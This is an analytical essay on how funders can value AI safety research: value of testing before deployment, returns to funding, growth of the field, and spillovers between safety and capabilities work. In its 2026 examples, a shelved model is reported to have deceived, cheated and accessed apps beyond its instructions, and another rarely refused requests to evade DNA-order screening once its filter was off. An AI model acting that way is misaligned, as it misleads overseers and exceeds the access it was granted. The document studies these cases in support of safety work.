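In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) estimated the value of sample information for nine trials proposed to SWOG, an American cancer research network. For each trial, they built a simple model of the disease, simulated possible results from a trial of the planned size, and compared the health outcomes and costs of decisions made with and without those results. They then multiplied the difference by the number of patients who would face the decision over ten years. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimates,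 and scored it again.

| Proposed trial (patients enrolled) | Estimated value, $ billion | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown primary (600) | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder (616) | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast (276) | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic (132) | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60) | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000) | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric (219) | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
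| Colorectal (86) | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102) | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores and the ranking changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. By the method's own standard, the estimates were worth nothing for those nine decisions, though the new ranking could have mattered if SWOG had had money for only a few trials. The proposal with by far the highest value kept the worst score. Carlson and colleagues report that an earlier British pilot also changed no decisions.

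The negative values come mainly from the price of new cancer drugs. A decision-maker who is free to ignore a result can't lose by having it, but if a trial shows that a drug works, doctors will presumably prescribe it even when it costs more than the $150,000 per year of healthy life that Carlson and colleagues set as the value of its benefit. After some investigators complained that this punished them for prices they didn't control, the team added a version without treatment costs, in which all nine values were positive.

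### A deployment decision

An AI company has built a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe. Deploying it is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it isn't, and withholding it is worth 0. The 500 has to come from a separate estimate of the harm, such as one from the willingness-to-pay method.

If the company deploys the system without knowing more, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If it could find out for certain whether the system was safe, it would deploy only a safe one, for an expected benefit of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 90 − 40 = 50, which is the most the company should pay for any test.

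Now suppose that a test flags 80% of unsafe systems but also 10% of safe ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Passes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 81% | 9% |
| Unsafe | 2% | 8% |

Of every 17 flagged systems, 8 are unsafe. Deploying a flagged system would lose 182 on average, so the company withholds it. The company deploys the systems that pass, because only 2 in 83 of them are unsafe. The expected benefit is 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 71, which is 31 more than without the test. The test is worth 31 because it saves 40 by stopping unsafe systems and loses 9 by stopping safe ones.

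If the test flags a fraction *d* of unsafe systems and *f* of safe ones, its value is 50*d* − 90*f*, or zero if that is negative. Raising detection from 80% to 90% would add 5, and cutting false alarms from 10% to 5% would add 4.5, so research on false alarms can be worth nearly as much as research on missed dangers. A test that flagged 50% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones would be worth nothing, because the company would do better to ignore it.

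A test's value also depends on what the company believed beforehand.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | Deploy | 50 | 31 |
| 1 in 6 | Either | 83 | 58 |
| 30% | Withhold | 70 | 33 |
| 60% | Withhold | 40 | 0 |

Information is most valuable when the decision is close. If a system has a 1% chance of being unsafe before testing, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the company should deploy a flagged system anyway. At 60%, a quarter of the systems that pass are still unsafe, which is too many to justify deploying them. At 30%, the test is useful because it lets the company deploy systems it would otherwise have withheld.

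Higher stakes don't necessarily make a test more valuable. If an unsafe system causes a loss of 5,000 instead of 500 and the chance is still 10%, the company withholds by default. Perfect knowledge is worth 90, but the test is worth nothing, because releasing the systems that pass would, on average, lose 100 from unsafe ones and gain only 81 from safe ones. A test that flagged 95% of unsafe systems would be worth 56. So when a mistake would be catastrophic, a mediocre test may be worth nothing to a funder while a very good one is worth a lot.

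The shared example gives similar results. Suppose its 1% chance of extinction comes from a single deployment, which would otherwise raise consumption permanently by 1%, a gain worth half a year's consumption per person. The company should withhold the system, and the test is worth about 31 days of consumption per person. If the risk is 0.1%, the company should deploy, and the test is worth about 34 days. At the break-even risk of about 0.28%, the test is worth about 127 days. These are enormous sums for a whole country, but they assume that the test would flag 80% of systems capable of causing extinction, and nobody can check that against past cases. SWOG's experts also struggled to say how uncertain they were, but Carlson and colleagues could use records of how often earlier trials had succeeded.

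### Measuring a risk and lowering it

A test doesn't change the system, but other safety research, such as work on a training method that makes models less likely to deceive people, changes the probability that the system is unsafe. Value-of-information analysis doesn't count the benefit of making the system safer, so the funder has to add it separately.

When the company deploys without a test, its expected benefit is 100 − 600*p*, where *p* is the chance that the system is unsafe. Lowering *p* by *r* therefore adds 600*r*. A training method that cut the chance from 10% to 5% would add 30, even if nobody learned anything about any particular system.

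| Chance that the system is unsafe | Expected benefit without the test | Expected benefit with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 71 |
| 5%, after better training | 70 | 80.5 |

The test alone adds 31 and the training alone adds 30, but together they add only 40.5, because better training leaves fewer unsafe systems for the test to find. A funder who valued the two projects separately and added the results would overestimate their combined value by half.

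Projects can also make each other more valuable. Suppose that a repair costs 60 and always makes a system safe. Repairing every system before release would bring 100 − 60 = 40, no better than deploying without testing. If the company instead repaired only the 17% of systems that the test flags, repairs would cost 10.2 averaged over all systems and recover a benefit of 17. The repair method, which was worthless without the test, would then add 6.8.

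SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case of testing followed by repair. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October. In a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model refused only 2.1% of requests with the separate biological screening software switched off. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and a week later it received an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

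OpenAI lowered the risk that SecureBio had measured, but it is harder to say by how much, because every version with the full safeguards had refused these requests from the start. The repair matters when someone bypasses the screening software or when OpenAI switches it off for trusted users.

### When a finding is worth nothing

A finding has no value if the decision would be the same without it. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of supervised HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, estimated that perfect information about everything in its model would be worth about $492 million. But better data on only patients' quality of life, or only the cost of treatment, would have been worth nothing. Sculpher (2011) argues in *Using economic modelling to contribute to the prioritisation and design* that funders should ask whether each proposed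 trial can contribute to better decisions. AI funders could ask the same about a proposed benchmark, even if an expert panel had ranked its topic highly.

Late findings lose some or all of their value. The trial for cancer of unknown primary was worth about $292,000 per patient, or $45 billion over ten years with 15,400 new patients a year. Carlson and colleagues valued it at only $16.4 billion, probably in large part because many patients would need treatment before the trial reported. Timing also mattered in Malawi, where Woods and colleagues valued research on HIV self-testing. A study of the programme's costs that reported within a year would avert 67,000 DALYs. Research on its health outcomes would avert 12,000, and only if the programme went ahead in the meantime.

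AI developers work to shorter deadlines. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, so a six-month study of the first model would have come too late to inform either release. Its results could still be useful if they applied to later models. This is a reason to favour research on methods that carry over from one model to the next. Harm can also begin before release, while a company's own staff use a model. OpenAI now requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, so such tests have to be ready even earlier.

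Findings are also worthless if they reach only people who can't act on them. If the company has a 25% chance of acting on an outside researcher's warning, the researcher's test is worth a quarter of 31, or about 8. More research won't fix this. Minelli and Baio make the same point about doctors who don't follow existing evidence, and recommend better ways of promoting good practice instead. A law that let a regulator block a release could raise the value of every test whose results reached the regulator.

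A test can even do harm if the company ignores some of the costs, as the doctors with expensive drugs may. Suppose an unsafe system would cost society 5,000, but the company would bear only 500 of it. If the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the company would deploy it without a test, and the test is worth 391 to society because it stops most of the unsafe systems. If the chance is 30%, the company would withhold the system without a test. With the test, it would deploy the systems that pass, and the company would gain 33 while society would lose 237. A funder therefore has to know what the company would do without the test in order to value it.

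### Release decisions in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

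Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so users probably lost only some weeks of access to a better model. False alarms may therefore do less harm than in the worked example, which would make tests more valuable.

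This is good evidence that safety findings can change a release when they arrive in time and reach someone with the power to act. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do, because outsiders hear about models that a company shelves but may never hear about warnings that it overrides. It is also unknown how much harm the model would have done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects to a private company making such decisions. If OpenAI had decided differently, the same test results might have had no value.

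Companies also have options between deploying a model and withholding it. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, after further evaluations, the company concluded that the model did have critical hacking abilities. It released the model to a limited set of organisations first and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

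The option of a restricted release changes what a test is worth. Suppose a restricted release in the worked example has a benefit of 60 if the system is safe and −50 if it isn't. Without a test, its expected benefit is 49, more than the 40 from full deployment. With the test, the company fully deploys systems that pass and restricts flagged ones, for an expected benefit of 72.4. The test is now worth 23.4 instead of 31, because the restrictions already prevent much of the harm.

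### From single studies to a safety share

To estimate a study's value, a funder has to name the decision, the person who will make it and the date, and then estimate what that person would do with and without the result. Setting safety's share of research effort this way means combining the values of many studies, which can't simply be added together. In the worked example, one test raises the expected benefit from 40 to 71. A second test with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, raises it only to 71.1. When the two tests disagree, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 1 in 6. At that probability, deploying and withholding are equally good, so the company gains almost nothing from the second result. A third test breaks the tie and raises the benefit to 82.3, a gain of about 11 that a funder would miss by stopping after the second.

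The total also depends on which decisions the funder lists. Suppose that AI companies make 20 major releases a year, and that each unit in the example is worth $10 million. One test per release would then bring an expected gain of $310 million per test. If each test costs $50 million to develop and run, the funder should pay for all 20, which would cost $1 billion a year. If capabilities research receives $50 billion, safety's share is 2%. If the funder lists 100 equally important decisions, including internal use and new regulations, the total is $5 billion and the share is 9%. Neither figure includes research that lowers the risk.

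Companies can value some capabilities research in the same way. A small training run, for example, may show whether a much larger one is worth paying for. Funders can then compare the value per dollar of particular safety tests and particular capabilities experiments.

The method is much less useful for basic research. Someone who studies how neural networks represent concepts may have no release in mind, and the work may not affect one for ten years. If the funder lists only known decisions, such research gets a value of zero, which is clearly too low if later tests depend on it. The funder could guess at the future decisions and their stakes, but the estimated value would then come mostly from those guesses.

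## What more safety money and labour would buy

Most of the methods require an estimate of how much another dollar of safety research would achieve. The parity rule assumes an answer, experts supply one in scoring exercises, and Jones had to guess. There is little direct evidence, but a funder can still work out which mistakes would do serious harm and how much new money safety researchers could use at once.

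### One budget, three curves

Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend and now gives 5 to safety. Capabilities research brings a benefit of 50 × ln(*C*), where *C* is its budget. All the funder knows about safety research is that raising its budget from 5 units to 10 would add a benefit of 10. At least three different curves relating safety spending to benefit fit that fact.

- Constant returns: every unit adds 2, however many came before it.
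- Logarithmic returns: every doubling adds 10.
- Threshold returns: safety research achieves nothing until its budget reaches 10 units, which solves the problem for a benefit of 10. Further money adds nothing.

The table shows the gain over the present split, after subtracting what capabilities research loses.

| Safety budget | Constant returns | Logarithmic returns | Threshold returns |
|---|---|---|---|
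| 10 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 22 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 73.2 | −27.7 | −56.8 |

Doubling the safety budget is equally good on all three curves, but the best budget is 75 units if returns are constant, about 22 if they are logarithmic and 10 if there is a threshold. A funder who doubled the budget and measured the result perfectly still couldn't tell which curve was right. Going to 75 units is a bad gamble, but going to 22 is a reasonable one because it gains a lot on two curves and loses nothing on the other.

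A threshold can also make the best safety budget zero. If solving the problem took 20 units, the benefit would be 10 but capabilities research would lose 11.2, so the funder would do better to close the safety programme.

### Logarithmic returns from ignorance

Few people would claim to know where such a threshold lies. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this ignorance is a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns from work on problems that people need to solve only once. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

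He assumes that each problem has a difficulty *D*: spending *D* solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. The funder doesn't know *D* even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for this, which is that no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*. A funder that uncertain has beliefs spread widely and smoothly over many sizes of budget. He approximates them with a log-uniform prior, which makes *D* as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion. If *x* is the smallest plausible difficulty and *y* the largest, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is

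ln(*z*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*).

Every doubling of total spending therefore raises the chance of success by the same amount. If success could require anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points.

If researchers have already spent $5 billion without solving the problem, the funder can rule out every difficulty below that. Doubling total spending to $10 billion then has a 13% chance of success, and spending just the next $1 billion has a 3.4% chance. If the largest plausible difficulty is $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, these chances rise to 23% and 6.1%.

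The logarithm applies to all the money ever spent on the problem, not to one year's budget. In the $1 trillion case, a second billion in the same year would add 2.9 points, or 85% as much as the first, so returns within a year are nearly constant. A funder who uses the parity rule to split a yearly budget is assuming that returns fall much faster. If the logarithm applies to total spending, a funder should instead bring each programme's cumulative total into line with the stakes. That could mean giving safety nearly all the money for years, since its total is so far behind.

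Cotton-Barratt offers the model as a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem, and he describes cases where it fails. It can fail when a project includes a large, predictable cost. For a programme that has to deliver a vaccine to billions of people, doubling a budget of $1 million does nothing, while doubling a budget of $100 billion might do a great deal. The model can also fail when there is a slow but reliable method with a known price, because success becomes much more likely once the budget reaches that price.

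Some problems can't be solved, however much is spent on them. Suppose the funder in the $1 trillion case started out thinking there was a 40% chance that the problem was unsolvable. After $5 billion without success, that chance has risen to 54%. Doubling the total to $10 billion then has a 6% chance of success, instead of the 13% it would have if the problem were certain to be solvable.

Safety also consists of many problems. If each solution helps independently and the difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of funding will solve about the same number of additional problems, so progress will still grow with the logarithm of funding. But if a safe system requires solving all of them, success depends on the hardest one. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty, in which case progress on the rest helps only a little.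 People who study oversight or deception may already have opinions about which of these descriptions fits, and a funder should use those opinions instead of a prior designed for problems whose difficulty is unknown.

### Evidence about returns

Agricultural economists can check their assumptions against decades of measured returns, and even their forecasts are more detailed than anything available for AI safety. In the Zimbabwean study, 50% more money for maize research would have raised its benefits by 43%. If benefits are proportional to the budget raised to a power *b*, then *b* is about 0.88, close to constant returns (*b* = 1).

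*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a *b* of 0.3 for AI safety, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, 50% more money produces only 13% more research. The 0.3 is a guess by Cook, who says he spent at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs, and sometimes only five.

Safety's best share depends on that guess. In the parity example with a 0.1% yearly risk and a 1% yearly gain in consumption, the best share is 24% if *b* is 0.1, 19% if it is 0.3 and 7% if it is 0.6, assuming the same *b* applies to capabilities research.

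Estimates of research output per dollar exist for a few programmes that train or attract safety researchers. They count quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to abler researchers and more relevant topics. Paying an established scientist to study trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) yields about 170 such years per $1 million, and paying a doctoral student yields 35. Undergraduate stipends yield 340. A social event at a machine-learning conference supposedly yields 29,000 per $1 million, because it cost only $5,200 and might persuade a few people to change fields. These figures measure the labour a programme attracts, weighted by its evaluators' judgment, rather than how much safer any AI system became.

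*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60. An earlier programme had more than 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000 (UK AISI, *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*). Training fellowships are even more selective, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

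The Alignment Project's shortlist is better evidence of whether more money would be well spent than its low acceptance rate, because most of the rejected proposals may have been poor. After checking feasibility, innovation and the ability of each team, the programme invited 101 full applications and funded 60. Funding the other 41 would have increased the number of projects by 68%. To expand further, the programme would have had to return to about 700 proposals that it had already turned down.

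Some funders have had more money than good proposals. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in early 2025 and said substantially more was available if applications were good enough. Many fellowships also leave places empty. A funder could measure the marginal return more directly by funding a random half of its borderline proposals. Two years later, it could ask reviewers to compare the results with those of the projects it had ranked highest.

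### How fast the field can grow

Roughly 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. That is growth of 40% a year, though technical staff grew by only 26% a year. If nobody leaves, the whole field would reach 10,000 people in 12.1 years at 20% annual growth, 8.4 years at 30% and 5.4 years at 50%.

A shortage of young people who want to do safety work doesn't seem to be the main limit. Fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Applications to one major training programme have grown by 80% a year, while the number of researchers with jobs in the field has grown by only 25%.

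A review of hiring evidence from April 2026 found that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, so they hired very selectively, looking for people who could work with little guidance. The review also found shortages of research managers, security specialists and heads of operations. Candidates for operations jobs tended to have either experience or commitment to the cause, but not both. Much of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from a few organisations, and there is very little recent information about policy jobs.

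Suppose funders raise the yearly budget from $1 billion to $10 billion overnight. The current budget pays for 1,100 people, at about $0.9 million each. The next table shows the total money left over in the full years before the field reaches 10,000 people, if spending per person stays the same.

| Yearly growth | Years to reach 10,000 people | Staff with under two years' experience | Money left over |
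|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.1 | 31% | $73 billion |
| 30% | 8.4 | 41% | $49 billion |
| 50% | 5.4 | 56% | $30 billion |

If the field grows faster, it spends the money sooner, but its researchers are less experienced on average. One calculator for people considering a safety career counts each of a researcher's first two years as 0.3 of a fully productive year, each of the next two as 0.7, and each later year as 0.8. By that measure, a field of 10,000 researchers would do the work of about 6,300 fully productive ones if it had grown by 20% a year, and about 5,000 if it had grown by 50% a year.

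Even if organisations could hire 8,900 people immediately, ten times the budget would buy only about five and a half times the research in the first year, and supervision would reduce that further. If each newcomer needed a tenth of an experienced colleague's time, supervision would take up the equivalent of 890 of the 1,100 people already in the field working full time.

Grants to established researchers in other fields can partly avoid this limit. Recipients of the Alignment Project's first grants included economists at Yale and MIT and a Stanford team working on more predictable ways to train AI models. These people already know how to run a research group, though they may need time to learn which safety problems matter. Funders who count only the staff of safety organisations will underestimate how much good research they could buy.

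More safety funding also requires people to choose the grants. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest that relies partly on guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 money went to 226 grants averaging about $1.8 million, and the same number of grants in 2026 would average $4.4 million. By one estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants. A former grant-maker says that promising proposals have gone unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. Hiring a few more assessors may therefore currently be worth more than adding to the fund.

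A sudden increase in safety funding is plausible. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since donors in the industry also care about global health and animal welfare.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario in which philanthropic money available for safety reaches $6.84 billion a year in 2028, 31 times its 2025 level. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it that year and can't use the full amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has accumulated unspent. The 31-fold increase is probably exaggerated, because it starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, about half of what the funder bulletin reports for Coefficient Giving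 alone. The estimates of what the field can use are assumptions. But the delay of several years is similar to the one in the table for 50% growth.

### Spending now or later

Money that researchers can't use well this year may be more useful later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that people can't see distant dangers clearly, so a researcher who starts early may study the wrong risk, or a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought that specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work that helped the field grow or change direction could be worth ten times as much now.

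Growth can bring benefits quickly. Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of research, worth 0.8 of a fully productive year, to train two newcomers. With the same productivity figures, the newcomers will have produced 1.2 years' worth of research by the end of their second year. If one of them would have joined the field anyway, the research gained won't exceed the research given up until the third year. Ord also notes that some research has to happen in sequence, so ten times as many people can't finish it in a tenth of the time. That is a reason to start such work early.

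When he wrote, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, because people will be least prepared then. But he also warns that safety specialists may already be betting too heavily on early arrival and neglecting slower investments, such as training students and founding new fields.

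Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate the best spending schedule. In their model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to save. The funder maximises the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, turns out well whenever it arrives. As preparation improves, the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

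They concluded that funders should spend 5–35% of their capital each year, compared with at most 3% at the time. If safety is hard, the best rate is at the top of that range when AGI is likely to arrive around 2030, and close to 5% when it is more likely around 2050. In most cases, the best schedule does 5–15% better than spending each year's investment returns, so moderate mistakes in timing do little harm. Being wrong about when AGI will arrive does more harm. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate that a funder who was nearly sure of a medium timeline, and then learned that the true one was short, could do 40% better by changing its spending.

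In the model, starting with $400 million gives a 9% chance of success, $4 billion gives 32%, and $40 billion gives 67%, after a small discount for successes that come later. The first tenfold increase adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 35. The second adds much less per dollar, but returns still fall more slowly than if they were logarithmic, in which case each tenfold increase would add the same number of points.

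These numbers come from about 40 adjustable inputs, many of them guesses. The $4 billion estimate was soon out of date, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. With half the capital, the chance of success in their model is 22%. The model also leaves out most research that the funder doesn't pay for, and it assumes that returns to spending stay constant over time, although Cook and Corlouer thought a shortage of people to vet projects was holding funders back.

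### When computing power replaces researchers

Hiring limits matter less if AI systems can do the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development by August 2026. If that freed staff from 26% of their work, the same people could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as much. If it freed them from 90%, they could do ten times as much, about the same increase as growing from 1,100 people to 10,000.

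Supervision reduces these gains. If checking AI-led work takes a fifth as long as people would have needed to do it, automating 26% of the work raises output by 26% instead of 35%, and automating 90% multiplies it by 3.6 instead of 10. Checking may take longer for safety than for capabilities, because a faster training method shows up in a benchmark score, while a flawed test for deception can look like a good one. If capabilities research became twice as productive and safety research 1.35 times as productive, a safety share of 5% would fall to 3.4% of effective research effort even if budgets stayed the same.

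Funders can also buy computing power much faster than they can train people. In the earlier company example, each safety researcher cost about $6.4 million a year, including $5.4 million of computing power. Suppose the field grew by 50% in the first year of the tenfold budget, to 900 technical staff and 750 other staff. If the technical staff each cost $6.4 million and the others still cost $0.9 million each, together they would use about $6.4 billion of the $10 billion. Without the extra computing power, they would use only $1.5 billion. Whether the additional experiments would be worth the money probably depends on how many of them AI systems can design and run without much help.

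Falling research costs are also a reason to wait. If automation halves the cost of a project every year, $1 million that pays for one project today will pay for four in two years. Waiting is then better if the results have more than a 25% chance of arriving in time to be useful. This argument doesn't apply to work that depends on calendar time, such as training supervisors or following a deployed system for a year. AI may also become good enough to do the most important safety research only when it is already dangerous, and researchers would then have to rely on results from systems they didn't trust.

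Cook and Corlouer considered a version of this in which funders get a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives and can spend some of their savings on last-minute work. Being able to spend 10% of their money over six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more in earlier years, so saving for a late burst of automated research didn't justify a small budget now. Cash might not be enough for that burst, because AI companies would probably want the same chips at the same time. A funder might need to reserve computing power in advance.

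## When safety and capabilities research affect each other

The condition for the best split adds the benefits of safety research and capabilities research as separate quantities. That is correct only if neither programme's results depend on the other's. In AI they do, because capabilities research can create the danger that safety researchers try to reduce, and each kind of research often produces results the other can use.

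Let *C* now stand for the effort that goes to capabilities research and *S* for the effort that goes to safety. Welfare is then

*G*(*C*) − *p*(*C*, *S*) × *L*,

where *G* is the gain from capabilities, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *L* the loss if it happens. At the best split, the expected loss that another unit of safety research prevents equals the gain from another unit of capabilities research minus the expected loss that it adds.

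Safety research can also advance capabilities directly. If a unit of safety research advances capabilities as much as 0.3 units of capabilities research, its value is the loss it prevents plus 0.3 times the net value of a unit of capabilities research. The added progress is a benefit if more capabilities research is worthwhile on balance, and a harm otherwise. Much of the argument about whether safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities is about which of these is true.

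Suppose a funder has 100 units and now gives 5 to safety. As before, capabilities research brings a gain of 50 × ln(*C*). The expected loss is 402/√*S*, so quadrupling the safety budget halves the loss. At the current safety budget, the loss is 180, as in the parity example with a 1% yearly risk.

| Link between the programmes | Best safety share |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| The expected loss is also proportional to capabilities research (and still 180 at present) | 48% |
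| Each unit of safety research also does the work of 0.3 units of capabilities research | 51% |
| Both of the links above | 62% |
| Each unit of capabilities research also does the work of 0.1 units of safety research | 32% |

If capabilities research adds to the danger, cutting it makes people safer, so the best share for safety rises. With a 0.1% yearly risk, this effect raises the share only from 11% to 12%. The best share also rises if safety research advances capabilities, because moving a unit of research to safety then reduces capabilities work by only 0.7 units. This is true even when capabilities add to the danger, since a funder who controls the whole budget can offset an unwanted advance by cutting capabilities research elsewhere, though a philanthropist who pays only for safety can't.

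### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards aligning stronger systems, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In a comment on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2–5%, but thought that someone would have developed RLHF anyway and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well.

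The critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, had behaved too badly to be commercially viable. That is some evidence against Christiano's view of the alternatives, though it relies on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16.

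If capabilities research raises consumption by 1% a year, bringing all progress forward by four weeks is worth about 14 days of consumption per person, and bringing it forward by 16 weeks is worth about 56 days. Using the shared example's value of life, raising the chance of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points would cancel the four-week gain, and raising it by about 0.09 points would cancel the 16-week gain.

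In *Features as Rewards*, a recent interpretability paper, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect claims the model had probably made up. They then rewarded the model for retracting or correcting those claims. When the probes ran alongside the model and picked the best of 32 attempted corrections, the model was 58% less likely to make things up, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much to run as the more powerful AI grader they imitated.

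Researchers have mostly used such probes to monitor or steer models. Here the same tool produced a better product, although a test of general capability would have shown no change. A funder who checks only capability benchmarks would miss this kind of spillover.

### Capabilities research that helps safety

Some safety research doesn't work until models are good enough. In the same discussion, Christiano said that most follow-up work to RLHF had worked poorly on GPT-3 but seemed to start working on later models. Methods based on debate and on breaking problems into parts turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

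Stronger models can also do safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private data. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the scores to plan the next attempt. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

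On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could try more than 150 methods, while the humans couldn't revise theirs. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human.

An earlier experiment is a reason for caution. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that Claude agents had closed 97% of a performance gap in a test where a weak model supervises a stronger one, while two human researchers had closed 23%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in a production model. The later agents did better on this point. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of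 Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. The 65% and 72% figures cover only the ten faults, which all had benchmarks already.

If stronger models make safety research more productive, the best safety share can fall, as the best level of spending sometimes does in Jones's model. In the 100-unit example without links, doubling what each unit of safety research achieves lowers the best share from 39% to 33%. But stronger models also bring new dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a tester might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

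### When a safer system comes out sooner

People often take more risks when their equipment is safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. Similarly, an AI company might release a safer system sooner or more widely. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its deceptive behaviour, and a training method that fixed the problem would probably have led to an earlier release.

Suppose the shared example's 1% risk over ten years comes from 200 major releases, 20 a year, each with a 0.005% chance of causing extinction. A project labelled as safety research lowers the risk per release by 20%, to 0.004%, but also lets companies release systems faster. If they make 25 releases a year, or 250 in total, the total risk is back at 1%. So the project lowers total risk only if it speeds up releases by less than 25%.

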